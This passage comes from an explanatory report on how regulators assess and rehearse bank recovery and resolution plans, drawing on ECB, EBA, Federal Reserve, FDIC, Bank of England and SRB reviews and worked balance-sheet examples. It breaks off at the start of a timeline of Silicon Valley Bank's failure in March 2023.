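The ECB's pandemic test used recovery plans from 2019, written before the pandemic. Besides the fall in capital, the ECB found that banks would lose 27% of their liquidity capacity if they could no longer borrow from professional investors. Raising half of the liquidity they had planned on would take six months instead of three. Many plans also depended on very few options, with two options supplying 80% of the total capacity at 37.5% of the banks.

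A second review, the ECB's *Challenging banks' capacity to recover from severe crises* (2021), had milder findings. Supervisors assessed the options under a very severe scenario and estimated capital recovery capacity at 15% below the banks' own figures. They rejected almost 30% of the "highly feasible" labels. The banks had allowed too little time for a quarter of the share issues and disposals the supervisors analysed. Timing was most realistic for options that a bank mostly controls itself, such as cost savings.

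The 60% is what banks lose if two kinds of option become completely impossible, and the 15% is how far supervisors disagreed with the banks' estimates. The 60% is the better guide to a crisis in which markets close, but a bank that relies on these markets should know both.

The pandemic did not test the plans, because public authorities stepped in. In *We are not out of the woods just yet* (2021), Kerstin af Jochnick of the ECB's supervisory board described the support as unprecedented. Governments guaranteed loans, and borrowers were allowed to delay payments. The ECB let banks run below their buffers, and in March 2020 it asked them all to stop paying dividends.

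The dividend request made it easier for banks to cancel dividends, which is one recovery option. When only one bank cancels its dividend, investors take it as a sign that the bank may be in trouble, but when every bank does so at the supervisor's request, investors learn little about any one of them. The permission to use buffers worked less well. Many banks didn't use them, and af Jochnick thought the reason might be stigma, market pressure or the automatic limits on payouts.

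### What supervisors ask for now

EU law requires banks to test their recovery plans against system-wide events as well as problems specific to the bank. Under the 2023 guidelines, supervisors can lengthen a bank's timelines, remove options, or reduce an option's estimated value by a percentage (a "haircut"). Their adjusted estimate of the bank's recovery capacity cannot exceed the bank's own. If that capacity is weak, the supervisor must either ask for specific improvements or declare the plan materially deficient.

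Many respondents told the EBA that its scenarios were too harsh. They said that a bank would never let its capital fall below the requirement without acting, and that the scenarios looked more like resolution than recovery. The EBA answered that the fall in capital shows what would happen if the bank did nothing, and that only a severe scenario tests all the options. This is a good answer, but a severe scenario doesn't necessarily test whether the bank could find buyers. A huge fraud could push a bank below its requirement while markets stayed open, and all its options would still work. The low end of the range is the useful figure, and its accuracy depends on the bank's assumptions about closed markets.

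The guidelines also encourage supervisors to compare each bank's options with those of its peers. GBIC, which represents German banks, objected that the focus should be on finding the best recovery strategy for each bank. Comparing plans shows when one bank is more optimistic than the rest, but not when they all rely on the same faulty assumption, such as that the stock market will stay open. To find that kind of problem, a supervisor would have to add the plans together and ask who could buy everything the banks plan to sell. The comparisons suggested in the guidelines don't include this step, although a supervisor that holds all the plans has much of the information it would need.

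The other main demand is preparation, such as getting shareholders' permission in advance to issue shares, collecting the documents a buyer would want to inspect, and separating a subsidiary's computer systems from the bank's. More than three-quarters of the groups in the EBA's 2017 comparison listed concrete steps of this kind, but usually only a few. Even the best plans didn't analyse whether the steps would be enough.

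Preparation can help a lot when only one bank is in trouble. If the invented bank cut the time needed to sell its foreign subsidiary from 24 months to 15, the sale would count toward its capacity, raising it from 7.4 points to 8.9. In system-wide stress, the bank would gain nothing because there would still be no buyer. Preparation may let one bank sell before the others, but if they all prepare, they will all just try to sell sooner.

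Recovery options hold up best when they do not need a private buyer. Supervisors found in 2021 that banks' liquidity options were largely effective, and a central bank can go on lending against good collateral when private lenders have stopped. It cannot supply capital this way, so banks need to have enough capital before the crisis starts. The average CET1 ratio of the banks under ECB supervision was 16.1% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues results of 2025 SREP and supervisory priorities for 2026-28* (2025). A bank at that level could lose 4 percentage points and still be above the invented bank's recovery threshold without selling anything. However, some banks are weaker than the average, and Zhang argues that no tool applied to one firm at a time can stop a panic.

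## How do regulators judge whether a bank can be wound down?

Regulators judge a bank's resolvability, or how feasible an orderly wind-down would be, by reading its plan and testing whether the bank could carry it out. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC decide whether each plan is credible and would allow an orderly resolution in bankruptcy. An orderly resolution must finish within a reasonable time and substantially reduce the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. In 2016 the two agencies failed the plans of five of the eight largest banks. In 2026 they found no formal weaknesses at any of the eight.

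### Only the parent goes bankrupt

Most of the largest US groups plan to use single point of entry through an ordinary bankruptcy court instead of Title II. Shortly before filing for bankruptcy, the parent would pass its spare money to its subsidiaries so that they can stay open.

For example, a hypothetical parent company owns a bank with $30 billion of capital and a securities firm worth $10 billion. The parent has also lent the bank $20 billion and holds $25 billion in cash. It owes its bondholders $45 billion, which leaves $40 billion for its shareholders. The bank then loses $50 billion on bad loans.

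| The bank's accounts, in $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the parent's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 500 | 450 | 475 |
| Owed to depositors and other outsiders | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Owed to the parent | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Capital | 30 | −20 | 25 |

The parent cancels its $20 billion loan, which brings the bank's capital back to zero, and then gives the bank its $25 billion of cash. The bank has $25 billion of capital again, and its depositors have lost nothing. The parent now owns subsidiaries worth $35 billion and owes $45 billion, so it files for bankruptcy. Its shareholders lose their whole $40 billion. The bondholders lose the other $10 billion and exchange their bonds for ownership of a new holding company that takes over the subsidiaries.

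The parent has to file for bankruptcy at the right time. It becomes insolvent once the bank's losses pass $40 billion. If customers will trust the bank only when it has at least $25 billion of capital, the parent can afford the rescue only until the losses reach $50 billion. At $75 billion, all of the parent's support would only bring the bank's capital back to zero. Directors have the same reasons to delay filing as they have to delay a recovery plan, and delaying the filing uses up the money needed for the resolution.

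Bondholders may object to the rescue. If the parent let the bank fail and kept its cash, it would have $25 billion in cash plus the securities firm, for a total that is also $35 billion. Many bondholders would rather have the cash than shares in a bank that has just lost $50 billion, and they could ask the court to reverse the payment. Large US groups have therefore signed secured support agreements, which are contracts that commit money to the subsidiaries in advance and pledge assets to back the promise.

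Foreign regulators could also disrupt the strategy by seizing a local subsidiary to protect local depositors. In a letter, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) asked Citigroup to identify all the approvals it would need in each important country, how it would get them, and what might prevent this.

### Debt that can take losses

Single point of entry works only if the parent has enough long-term debt. By the time the parent fails, losses may have wiped out most of its shareholders' money, so someone else has to absorb the remaining losses. Depositors would run if they expected to bear them, but holders of a ten-year bond can't demand their money back early. They can only sell the bond to another investor or refuse to buy the next one.

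The parent's bondholders also rank behind the subsidiaries' creditors. Their claim is on the parent, which gets only what is left in each subsidiary after that subsidiary has paid its own debts.

In 2015 the FSB set an international standard for "total loss-absorbing capacity", which counts both capital and eligible long-term debt. Since 2022 the standard has required most of the world's largest banks to have capacity equal to at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets. The US version sets a separate minimum for long-term debt, so a banking group cannot meet the whole requirement with capital that may be gone when it fails. The EU and the UK have similar requirements.

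This debt moves the loss to investors such as pension funds and insurers. In a system-wide crisis, the same investors may hold the bonds of several failing banks, so a strategy that works for one bank may be much harder to use for four at once.

### Four estimates of what resolution needs

A parent company can't know when to file for bankruptcy unless it knows how much money its subsidiaries will need afterwards. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2019) ask for four estimates in their final guidance for the eight largest banking groups.

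| Estimate | What the group has to work out | In the invented group |
|---|---|---|
| RCAP (resolution capital adequacy and positioning) | How much loss-absorbing capacity it has, and where in the group to keep it | $20 billion in the bank, as a loan the parent can cancel, and $25 billion at the parent |
| RCEN (resolution capital execution need) | How much capital the subsidiaries will need once the parent files | $45 billion, to lift the bank from −$20 billion to $25 billion |
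| RLAP (resolution liquidity adequacy and positioning) | How much cash each subsidiary would need under stress, and where to keep it | Enough for the bank and the securities firm to pay their own bills for at least 30 days |
| RLEN (resolution liquidity execution need) | How much cash the subsidiaries will need from the filing until they are stable | Expected withdrawals, plus what the subsidiaries need for daily business |

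"Positioning" money in subsidiaries or at the parent involves a trade-off. Money already in a subsidiary is sure to be there in a crisis, which reassures foreign regulators, but the group may not be able to move it if a different subsidiary has the losses. Money at the parent can go wherever the group needs it, provided the parent sends it.

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board. Banks once hired him to check these models. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he called them "highly assumptions-driven" and less rigorous than other financial models. He objected that estimates found only in guidance can restrict how a group uses its money and may help determine when it goes bankrupt. He wants the agencies to give these estimates a sound legal and analytical basis or, preferably, to drop them.

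He is right about the assumptions. The invented bank needs $45 billion in cash if it expects depositors to withdraw 10% of the $450 billion it owes, and $67.5 billion if it expects 15%. The difference is nearly as much as all the cash the parent has, and nobody can say in advance which figure is correct. But without estimates, the directors would still have to decide when to file, and would have to guess the figures during the crisis. It would be better to calculate a range and file while the parent can still afford the high end of it.

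### From a shortcoming to a forced sale

The Federal Reserve and FDIC sort weaknesses in a bank's plan into two grades. A "shortcoming" raises questions about whether the plan is feasible, while a "deficiency" could undermine its feasibility, according to *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). The agencies can impose sanctions only if both find a deficiency and declare that the plan is not credible or would not allow an orderly resolution.

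| Stage | What the agencies can do |
|---|---|
| Shortcoming | Tell the bank to fix it in its next plan, and consider failing that plan if it does not |
| Deficiency in the view of only one agency | Treat it as a shortcoming |
| Deficiency in the view of both agencies | Set a deadline for a corrected plan |
| Bank misses the deadline or its correction is inadequate | Raise its capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict its growth, activities or operations |
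| Bank still has not fixed it two years after those sanctions began | Order it to sell assets or businesses, after consulting the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US financial regulators |

The agencies have never gone as far as ordering a sale.

### The failures of 2014 and 2016

The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC found significant gaps, and in April 2013 they told the banks to address five obstacles, including competing insolvency proceedings in different countries and the risk that trading partners would terminate their contracts. In August 2014 they criticised the next round of plans, from 11 banks, for assumptions that were "unrealistic or inadequately supported". The FDIC's board declared these plans not credible. The Federal Reserve did not make the same finding, so no sanctions could follow, as the law firm Cleary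 Gottlieb (2014) pointed out.

*Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) reports that in April 2016 the Federal Reserve and FDIC both failed the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave the five banks until October 1 to correct them. Only the FDIC failed Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve failed Morgan Stanley's, so those two banks received the lesser finding of shortcomings. Citigroup's was the only plan in which neither agency found a deficiency.

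Gould considers this unfair. He says the agencies told the banks to skip their 2014 plans, then failed their 2015 plans for not meeting expectations the agencies had never published. He also says the guidance they issued with the results was binding in practice, because a bank that ignored it risked sanctions. The complaint is serious because a bank can't prepare for a test without knowing the criteria. Regulators therefore have reason to publish the criteria first, and the agencies did later put the guidance out for public comment.

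Four of the five banks fixed their deficiencies by the deadline. Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three, leaving problems with its legal structure and the services its subsidiaries shared. According to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*, the agencies complained that much of the bank's approach to simplifying its legal structure consisted of a few aspirational sentences.

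In December 2016 the Federal Reserve and FDIC barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary, because its resolution plan had fallen short. If its revised plan, due in March 2017, had also failed, they would have capped its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016 level, according to their announcement, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). That threat gave the bank a strong reason to correct its plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it had done so.

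### What a change of inputs revealed

By the time the banks filed their 2023 plans, the agencies were testing the plans as well as reading them. They asked Citigroup to simulate unwinding its derivatives in a scenario different from the one in its plan. The bank had to do this once quickly and again after taking time to check its figures. Its systems could not properly take in the new scenario, and some of its data was unreliable. As a result, its estimates of the capital and liquidity it would need were materially inaccurate.

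The other weaknesses that year also involved derivatives. Bloomberg (2024) reported that JPMorgan could not update some economic conditions when it calculated its needs, that Bank of America's plan would not work for some transactions, and that Goldman Sachs had not fully captured the complexity of its portfolio.

A plan that works only in the scenario it was written for will probably fail in a real crisis, which is unlikely to match that scenario. The flaw is hard to see on paper because the plan's figures may all be consistent with one another. An AI developer's plan for withdrawing a model could have the same flaw if it covered only one kind of safety failure.

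The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve called it a shortcoming, and the milder finding prevailed. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, voted against his agency's position. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (2024), he argued that the data problems were longstanding, that supervisors were already pursuing them through several enforcement actions, and that the bank was working on them. The test therefore showed how bad data that supervisors already knew about would affect the bank's calculations during a failure.

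The agencies gave Citigroup until September 1, 2024 to send a timetable for repairs, and asked for independent confirmation that the repairs worked. They also asked how the bank would keep its critical operations going if, after the parent company filed for bankruptcy, it had much less capital and cash than it needed. Their examples of possible responses included slowing payments and negotiating with trading partners.

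### Clean letters, and doubts about American Express

In May 2026, the Federal Reserve and FDIC reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest US banks or of 56 foreign banks (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). They also concluded that the four banks with derivatives weaknesses had all addressed them.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the banks and how much from more lenient regulators. Moore & Van Allen, a law firm, notes that at least some of the eight had received a shortcoming in every earlier cycle. The banks had improved their testing, and in exercises they showed they could speed up asset sales and delay less important payments. But the agencies also had fewer staff and relied partly on the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors to confirm that the derivatives problems were gone. The agencies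 gave much less detailed instructions for the next plans, due in 2027, though they still expect to run more tests. Gould thought even these letters went too far and abstained from the FDIC's vote.

American Express received a less favorable letter in September. It had been exempt from filing since 2019, but in August 2024 it moved into a category of larger or riskier banks that must file. American Express' *2025 Resolution Plan* (2025) does not use single point of entry. The parent and its main operating company would go to bankruptcy court, while the FDIC would take over the insured bank and move its business to a temporary bridge bank. The bankrupt companies and the FDIC would then sell everything to a single buyer to keep the card business and its payment network together.

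American Express's plan depends on a bankruptcy court and the FDIC finishing their sales at about the same time. The company expects them to cooperate because the business is worth more in one piece. It names large global financial institutions as the most likely buyers, though they might be short of capital in system-wide stress. The plan includes other ways to sell the business, but the company expects none of them to bring in more money.

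Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that the agencies found "significant uncertainty" about whether American Express's plan was feasible, but issued no formal deficiency to the company or to any of the 14 other banks in that round. Comptroller Gould voted against the feedback letter to American Express. *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026) reports his objections that the agencies had neither detailed their concerns nor explained what would happen if the company failed to address them, and that the changes most likely to protect it from sanctions would be costly and inappropriate.

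If Gould's description is accurate, the letter was a poor compromise. When the agencies find a formal shortcoming, they describe the weakness and the required remedy. An informal warning leaves the company to guess how much restructuring would satisfy them, even though it looks milder.

### Britain and the European Union

The Bank of England asks major British banks to assess themselves first. Each bank has to show that it would have enough financial resources in a resolution, that it could keep operating while the authorities restructured it, and that it could coordinate and communicate with the authorities and with markets. Each bank publishes a summary of its assessment, and the Bank of England publishes its view of each bank.

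The Bank of England's first assessment, in June 2022, covered eight banks. It concluded that a major UK bank could fail safely and stay open, with shareholders and investors bearing losses first. It also found shortcomings at three of the eight and areas for further work at six. The Bank published a second assessment in August 2024. Because it would run the resolution itself, it has a direct interest in whether a bank's preparations would work. In the US, by contrast, the two agencies judge a plan that a bankruptcy court would have to supervise.

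EU law lets a resolution authority act before a bank is in trouble. If the authority finds a "substantive impediment" to resolution, it notifies the bank, which normally has four months to propose a solution. If the proposal isn't good enough, the authority can order the bank to sell assets, stop certain activities, issue more loss-absorbing debt, or change its legal structure. The measures must be proportionate, and the bank can challenge them.

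European authorities can legally act sooner than American regulators, who can force a sale only after a bank has failed to correct its plan and faced two years of lesser sanctions, but they have been reluctant to use this power. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, criticised the Single Resolution Board's plans for still not properly identifying substantive impediments and ways to remove them. The Board has preferred to set expectations and work with each bank to meet them. This avoids legal fights, but a bank has less reason to hurry if it doubts that the authority will ever give an order.

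### What banks changed

| Change | How it helps in a failure | Example | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer legal entities | There are fewer separate insolvencies to coordinate | American Express merged two insured banks and closed its only Cayman Islands branch | The company |
| Service contracts that survive failure | Staff and computer systems stay available to the parts that remain open | American Express rewrote contracts between its subsidiaries | The company, while preparing to file again |
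| Funds placed in advance | Subsidiaries get money before creditors can block it | Support agreements at the largest US groups | The groups, under pressure from guidance |
| Limits on expansion | The group doesn't become harder to wind down | Wells Fargo, December 2016 to April 2017 | Regulators, by order |
| A separate retail bank | Ordinary deposits are apart from investment banking | The largest UK banks, since 2019 | Parliament, by law |

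Most of these changes were partly voluntary and partly compulsory. Guidance did not formally require a bank to reorganise, but a bank that ignored it might fail its next review. Not every change can be attributed to living wills. American Express counts the merger of its two banks among its efforts to become easier to resolve, but companies also merge subsidiaries to save money.

Studies of the plans' effects have the same difficulty. *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) compared banks that had to write living wills with "synthetic" banks, each a mix of exempt banks weighted so that its funding costs had moved like the real bank's before the rule. The paper estimated that the requirement raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points), or about 10% of its total funding costs. The effect was larger for the most systemically important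 banks. It came mainly from shareholders demanding higher returns, while the cost of deposits hardly changed. We would expect this if investors had become less confident of a bailout, since deposit insurance still protected most depositors.

The Dodd-Frank Act also applied stress tests and other stricter rules to large banks in the same period, so a comparison with smaller banks cannot fully separate the effect of living wills from the effect of those rules. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, studied the post-crisis reforms together. They used bank debt prices and estimates of each bank's insolvency risk to infer how likely investors thought a bailout was. For the largest US banks, that likelihood fell substantially after Lehman's failure, and borrowing became more expensive for a given level of risk. The result supports the reforms as a package, including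 loss-absorbing debt, but does not show how much living wills contributed.

*Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* (Goldberg and Meehl, 2020) found that large groups had reduced their number of legal entities since the crisis but remained very complex. The number of entities is also a crude measure of how easily a group can be wound down. Closing a hundred dormant companies might not help at all, while merging two that share a vital computer system could remove a serious obstacle.

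### Simplification or paperwork?

Good evidence supports the claim that plans are a paper exercise. Gould, who has drafted some himself, says they take large teams months or years to produce and are too unwieldy for anyone to consult in a crisis. GlobalCapital went further in an editorial on the 2014 findings, *What a way to make a living (will)*. It accepted that simpler legal structures and limits on terminating derivatives were sensible, but asked why regulators needed to package them in a living will when they could simply require them.

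Regulators can require some things directly, without a living will. The best example is loss-absorbing debt, for which they can set a minimum amount. Shared services are harder to regulate this way. A general rule can require every bank to keep its payment systems running after a failure, but each bank still has to find out which subsidiary employs the engineers, who owns the software, and whether the contract ends when the parent goes bankrupt, even if it doesn't call the result a living will.

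Wells Fargo is the clearest example of a review that led to more than paperwork. The agencies named specific faults, set a deadline, and restricted the bank's growth when it missed the deadline. Citigroup's test also produced something a longer document would not have, because the bank had to calculate an answer it had not prepared. The case for a shorter plan is therefore much stronger than the case for dropping the tests and sanctions. A bank could leave out most of the narrative and still keep an up-to-date map of its shared services, a calculation it can rerun with new figures, and contracts that will stay in force when the parent fails.

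## How are the plans rehearsed?

Banks and regulators rehearse the plans in exercises that range from a discussion around a table to a timed simulation on a bank's computer systems. A single exercise rarely covers a whole plan. It might test whether a bank can list its contracts in a few hours, or whether its board can decide in time to sell a subsidiary.

### From a discussion to a drill

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which writes the resolution plans for the largest euro area banks, asks those banks to show they could carry out their part of the plans. The first five exercises in this table come from the SRB's *Operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025). Authorities hold the sixth among themselves.

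| Exercise | What participants do | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop exercise | Go through a written procedure and discuss their roles | Missing steps, or tasks that nobody owns | Whether anyone can do the steps |
| Walkthrough | Discuss each step and demonstrate it | Staff who don't know their task or lack access to a system | Whether they could do it against the clock |
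| Management simulation | Executives and directors make the decisions in an invented crisis | Slow approvals, or directors who don't know the plan | What they would decide with their own jobs at risk |
| Operational simulation | Staff carry out the procedure in real time | Bad data and slow systems | How depositors and investors would react |
| Drill | Staff carry out a few steps without warning | Whether the steps work without special preparation | Anything beyond those steps |
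| Cross-border exercise | Heads of authorities from several countries talk through a bank failure | Conflicting laws or expectations | Whether each country would cooperate when its own depositors stood to lose |

The SRB calls the two simulations and the drill "dry runs". Even the drill is only partly a surprise, because the bank knows in advance which quarter the drill will take place in, and its resolution team gets 24 hours' notice.

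Some rehearsals test a single capability. For example, whoever takes over a failed bank needs to know which contracts keep its offices and computers running. The SRB wants banks to produce this information from their databases in about four hours, then compare it with the original contracts and explain any mismatch. Without the comparison, a bank could pass by quickly producing a wrong list. An AI developer could similarly test whether it can quickly produce an accurate list of everyone using a particular model.

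Valuing a bank's assets over a weekend is harder to rehearse. The authorities need a valuation to decide how much debt to write down. The SRB's *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026) reports that collecting the data on request was too slow in past crises. The SRB now wants each bank to keep the data in a permanent, regularly updated store, but it has given banks until 2030 to meet its expectations on valuation.

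The SRB planned 214 tests at 78 banks for 2026, an average of fewer than three per bank. At that pace, most of a bank's plan goes untested in any one year, although the programme should cover every area over three years.

### A bail-in dry run, step by step

Each bank has a playbook for a bail-in, meaning step-by-step instructions for its staff, and the dry run tests whether they work.

The bank and the SRB's team choose a loss for the exercise. Suppose the invented bank from the earlier sections, with €14 billion of CET1 capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, loses €16 billion on bad loans. Its capital falls to −€2 billion. Writing off €2 billion of debt brings its capital back to zero, and turning more debt into shares rebuilds it.

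The dry run can include recalculating risk-weighted assets under the chosen scenario, because the lost loans no longer count as assets. If those loans all had a 100% risk weight, risk-weighted assets have fallen to €84 billion, and the bank needs another €10.1 billion to reach a CET1 ratio of 12%. If the bank couldn't update the figure quickly, it would seem to need €12 billion, and the authorities might convert €1.9 billion of debt unnecessarily.

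The people who would do the work in a real failure do it in the test, including any executives who must approve a step. Consultants may not stand in for them. SRB staff may watch in silence or introduce an "inject", an unexpected change such as missing data after a cyberattack. The SRB also encourages banks to appoint an independent observer from another part of the bank, such as internal audit, or from outside.

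Banks must produce data that is no more than a day old when the test begins. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) generally avoids holding tests at the end of a month or quarter, when banks prepare their accounts anyway.

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Data on the debts the authorities could write down or convert | 24 hours in a real failure; up to three business days in a test |
| Balance sheet, profit and loss statement, and capital after the bail-in | Normally the same, or longer if the scenario is complex |
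| Instructions for the securities depositories, which record who owns the bank's shares and bonds | Prepared during the exercise, though staff may use templates |
| The bank's report on the outcome | Within one month |
| The independent observer's separate report | Within one month |

Staff also try out the changes on a test version of the bank's systems, for example by cancelling a sample of bonds and opening accounts for the new shareholders. The SRB had wanted every bank to have a test environment by December 2026, but it dropped that deadline, according to its *Feedback statement Operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025). A bank now needs one only when its testing programme calls for it. Until then, the bank can walk through the accounting steps and submit spreadsheets and screenshots as evidence. This is cheaper, but a spreadsheet can't show whether the real accounting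 system would accept the changes.

After a test, the bank writes a report that lists each departure from the playbook, the options considered for each decision, the weaknesses found, and a timetable for fixing them. The bank then updates the playbook and sends any significant changes to the SRB, which uses the test results in its next assessment of the bank. A later test can check whether the fixes work.

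Some rules make the test easier than a real failure. The three-day deadline allows for labour law and staff availability, and the SRB says it must not compensate for slow computers. But a bank that has only delivered the data in three days has not shown it can do it in one day. Banks may also skip the wait for steps that depend on others, though that wait can be the slowest part of a real crisis.

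Injects make the test harder, and banks resisted them. The European Banking Federation (2025), which represents banks, argued that officials should not intervene without first agreeing exactly how they would participate. The SRB kept the right to use injects, but only for procedures the bank has already tested, and it warns the bank that one may come. This order is sensible because a first test will usually find plenty of faults without a surprise, while a bank that has passed the same test twice may have learned little more than how to pass it. Citigroup's trouble with an unfamiliar derivatives scenario showed how much changing the inputs can uncover.

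### Rehearsing a recovery plan

EU law does not explicitly require dry runs of recovery plans, although some supervisors ask for them. The EBA's *Report on recovery plans dry runs* (2026) examined plans that 16 cross-border banking groups had submitted in the second half of 2024. Two-thirds of the groups had held at least one dry run, but none had tested every part of its plan in one exercise. The exercises whose length banks reported lasted from an hour or two to a couple of days, after weeks or months of preparation.

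Banks most often tested whether they could carry out their recovery options, particularly those that raise cash, such as pledging collateral or selling securities. Many also tested how news of a breached indicator would reach the people who must decide what to do. Banks tested communication less often, even though a badly worded announcement could start a run.

Most banks that held dry runs found something to change. They revised the steps for involving senior managers after a breach, and added or amended preparations for particular options. In a few cases they raised or lowered their estimate of how feasible an option was. These changes correct the vague procedures and untested assumptions that supervisors had criticised for years. But the EBA also found that some banks reported positive results, drew no lessons and did not follow up. These tended to be banks that had held the exercise only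 because a supervisor asked for it.

In the United States, the OCC added a testing standard to its recovery planning guidelines in October 2024. According to OCC (2024), banks with at least $100 billion in assets should test their plans at least once a year, and again after changing them significantly in response to a material event. The test should consider each element of the plan, but a bank need not check every indicator or option every year. If the bank finds a critical fault, it should correct the plan as soon as feasible.

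One commenter wanted the OCC to accept a "capabilities assessment", which would check only whether a bank could carry out its plan in time. The OCC replied that this could miss gaps in the plan itself, such as a missing indicator, and would not show whether the plan could restore the bank's finances. Moore & Van Allen's *OCC revises recovery planning guidelines for large banks* points out that the Federal Reserve and FDIC's tests of resolution plans focus on the underlying capabilities.

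The OCC's argument is sound, since a bank might sell a subsidiary smoothly and still be short of capital. However, the OCC did not expect any bank to sell a business as a test, so the sale price, often the least certain figure in the plan, would remain an estimate. Banks newly covered by the guidelines had two years to comply with the testing standard, according to Deloitte (2024), and the OCC withdrew the guidelines before that period ended.

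### What the FDIC had not practised

Regulators also need to rehearse. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) examined how well the agency had prepared for the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. It concluded that the FDIC's readiness was "not sufficiently mature" to ensure a consistently efficient response.

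The FDIC's guidance included a typical timeline for the failure of a large regional bank. The real failures were much faster.

| | Heightened monitoring | Final preparations |
|---|---|---|
| FDIC's typical timeline | 180 days | 90 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | None | 1 day |
| Signature | None | 2 days |
| First Republic | 48 days | 4 days |

In November 2022, a senior FDIC official had told an advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail by running out of cash, and that it would happen quickly. Yet the guidance still relied on the monitoring period as the time when the two FDIC divisions that share the work on a large failure were likely to discuss who would do what. There was no monitoring period for the first two banks.

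The FDIC's division in charge of large banks held exercises in 2022. In one that November, staff discussed three questions about Signature, and one lesson was that the FDIC would probably have to liquidate the bank. When Signature failed in March 2023, the FDIC instead moved all of its deposits to a bridge bank, after the government invoked an emergency exception to the rule that the FDIC must choose the cheapest method of resolving a failed bank. Staff had also proposed a full simulation of a bridge bank, but the two divisions had not held it before the banks failed.

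The lack of joint practice caused problems. Staff in the second division were generally unfamiliar with the large-bank procedures and used their own. The divisions duplicated work and sent the failed banks' employees multiple requests for data. Some officials joined the board of a bridge bank without training. The FDIC had offered an online course for that role since 2018, but nobody had told them in advance that they might need it. Before the failures, the divisions had written 11 memos dividing up their responsibilities. Afterwards, the FDIC decided to revise three, retire or merge the other eight, and write six new ones.

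A joint exercise would probably have exposed many of these problems, but it would not have fixed all of them. The large-bank procedures still had 35 high-priority gaps that staff had already identified. In the branch responsible for resolution, 28 of 97 authorised positions were vacant in February 2023. The agency needed people to close the gaps it knew about more than it needed another exercise.

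The FDIC did resolve all three banks, and some of its preparations worked well. It had agreed on updated chartering documents with the OCC and set up a programme for finding executives. FDIC officials said these preparations allowed it to quickly open two bridge banks and appoint their chief executives. Preparing documents and services in advance can be valuable even without a full rehearsal.

The inspector general made 11 recommendations, including regular joint exercises between the divisions. The FDIC accepted them all and planned to carry them out by June 30, 2026. In July 2024, the FDIC adopted a rule requiring periodic tests of large banks' capabilities, such as filling an online data room for potential buyers. It has since proposed to end that testing.

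### Exercises across borders

When a global bank fails, authorities in several countries have to act within hours of one another. The heads of the American and British authorities have held joint exercises since 2014, and the euro area authorities joined in 2016 (SRB, 2022). The most recent exercise took place in Washington on April 18, 2026. Participants included finance ministries, central banks and resolution authorities (SRB, 2026).

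The FDIC's *U.S., European Officials to Hold Planned Coordination Exercise on Cross-Border Resolution Planning* (2016) calls that year's event a "discussion exercise". A discussion can show that one country needs a court's approval before it can act, or that two authorities each expect the other to lend to the bank. It also lets officials meet before they have to make urgent decisions together. But it does not commit anyone. A finance minister who agrees in an exercise to leave money in a foreign subsidiary may decide differently when voters at home are losing their savings.

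### Why a pass proves less than a failure

A failed rehearsal is stronger evidence of how a bank would perform in a crisis than a successful one. A bank that can't produce a list of its debts in a calm week will almost certainly not manage it in a crisis. Staff who succeed in the rehearsal may still fail in a crisis, because they knew the test was coming, had their managers' full attention and weren't worried about their own jobs.

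A rehearsal is weaker evidence than a real crisis, but how much weaker depends on what the bank tested. A database that produces an accurate list on an ordinary day will probably do so during a run. A board that agrees to issue shares at a low price in a simulation gives up nothing, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure from real shareholders. Rehearsals have a similar limit for regulators, who face no political pressure when they impose simulated losses on bondholders.

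The choice of scenario also limits the evidence an exercise can provide. An exercise has to fit into the available time and give the participants something to do, so its designers have reason to avoid a crisis in which every option fails. They also tend to choose a crisis that moves slowly enough for the procedures to keep up. The simplest correction is to shorten the timeline until the plan fails. If a bank needs two days to raise cash, an exercise that gives it six hours will show which steps it must complete before a crisis begins.

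## Were the plans used when banks failed in 2023?

The plans were mostly not used. The FDIC had a resolution plan for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) but had not finished reviewing it. Swiss regulators considered their plan for Credit Suisse ready but arranged a takeover instead. Some of the preparation behind the plans was still useful in both cases.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Zhang describes SVB, which served technology companies, as unusually fragile. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, and over 40% of its assets were securities it planned to hold to maturity. Those securities lost value as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

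Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, under the FDIC's own rule for insured banks. The plan described failure as "unlikely" and gave the FDIC several options, including selling the bank whole or in parts. But according to FDIC officials, it named no potential buyers and did not explain how much cash the bank would need or how the bank would communicate in a crisis. SVB failed three months after filing the plan, and the FDIC takes about four months to review one.

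| March 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | SVB announced that it had to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses, and depositors began to leave |
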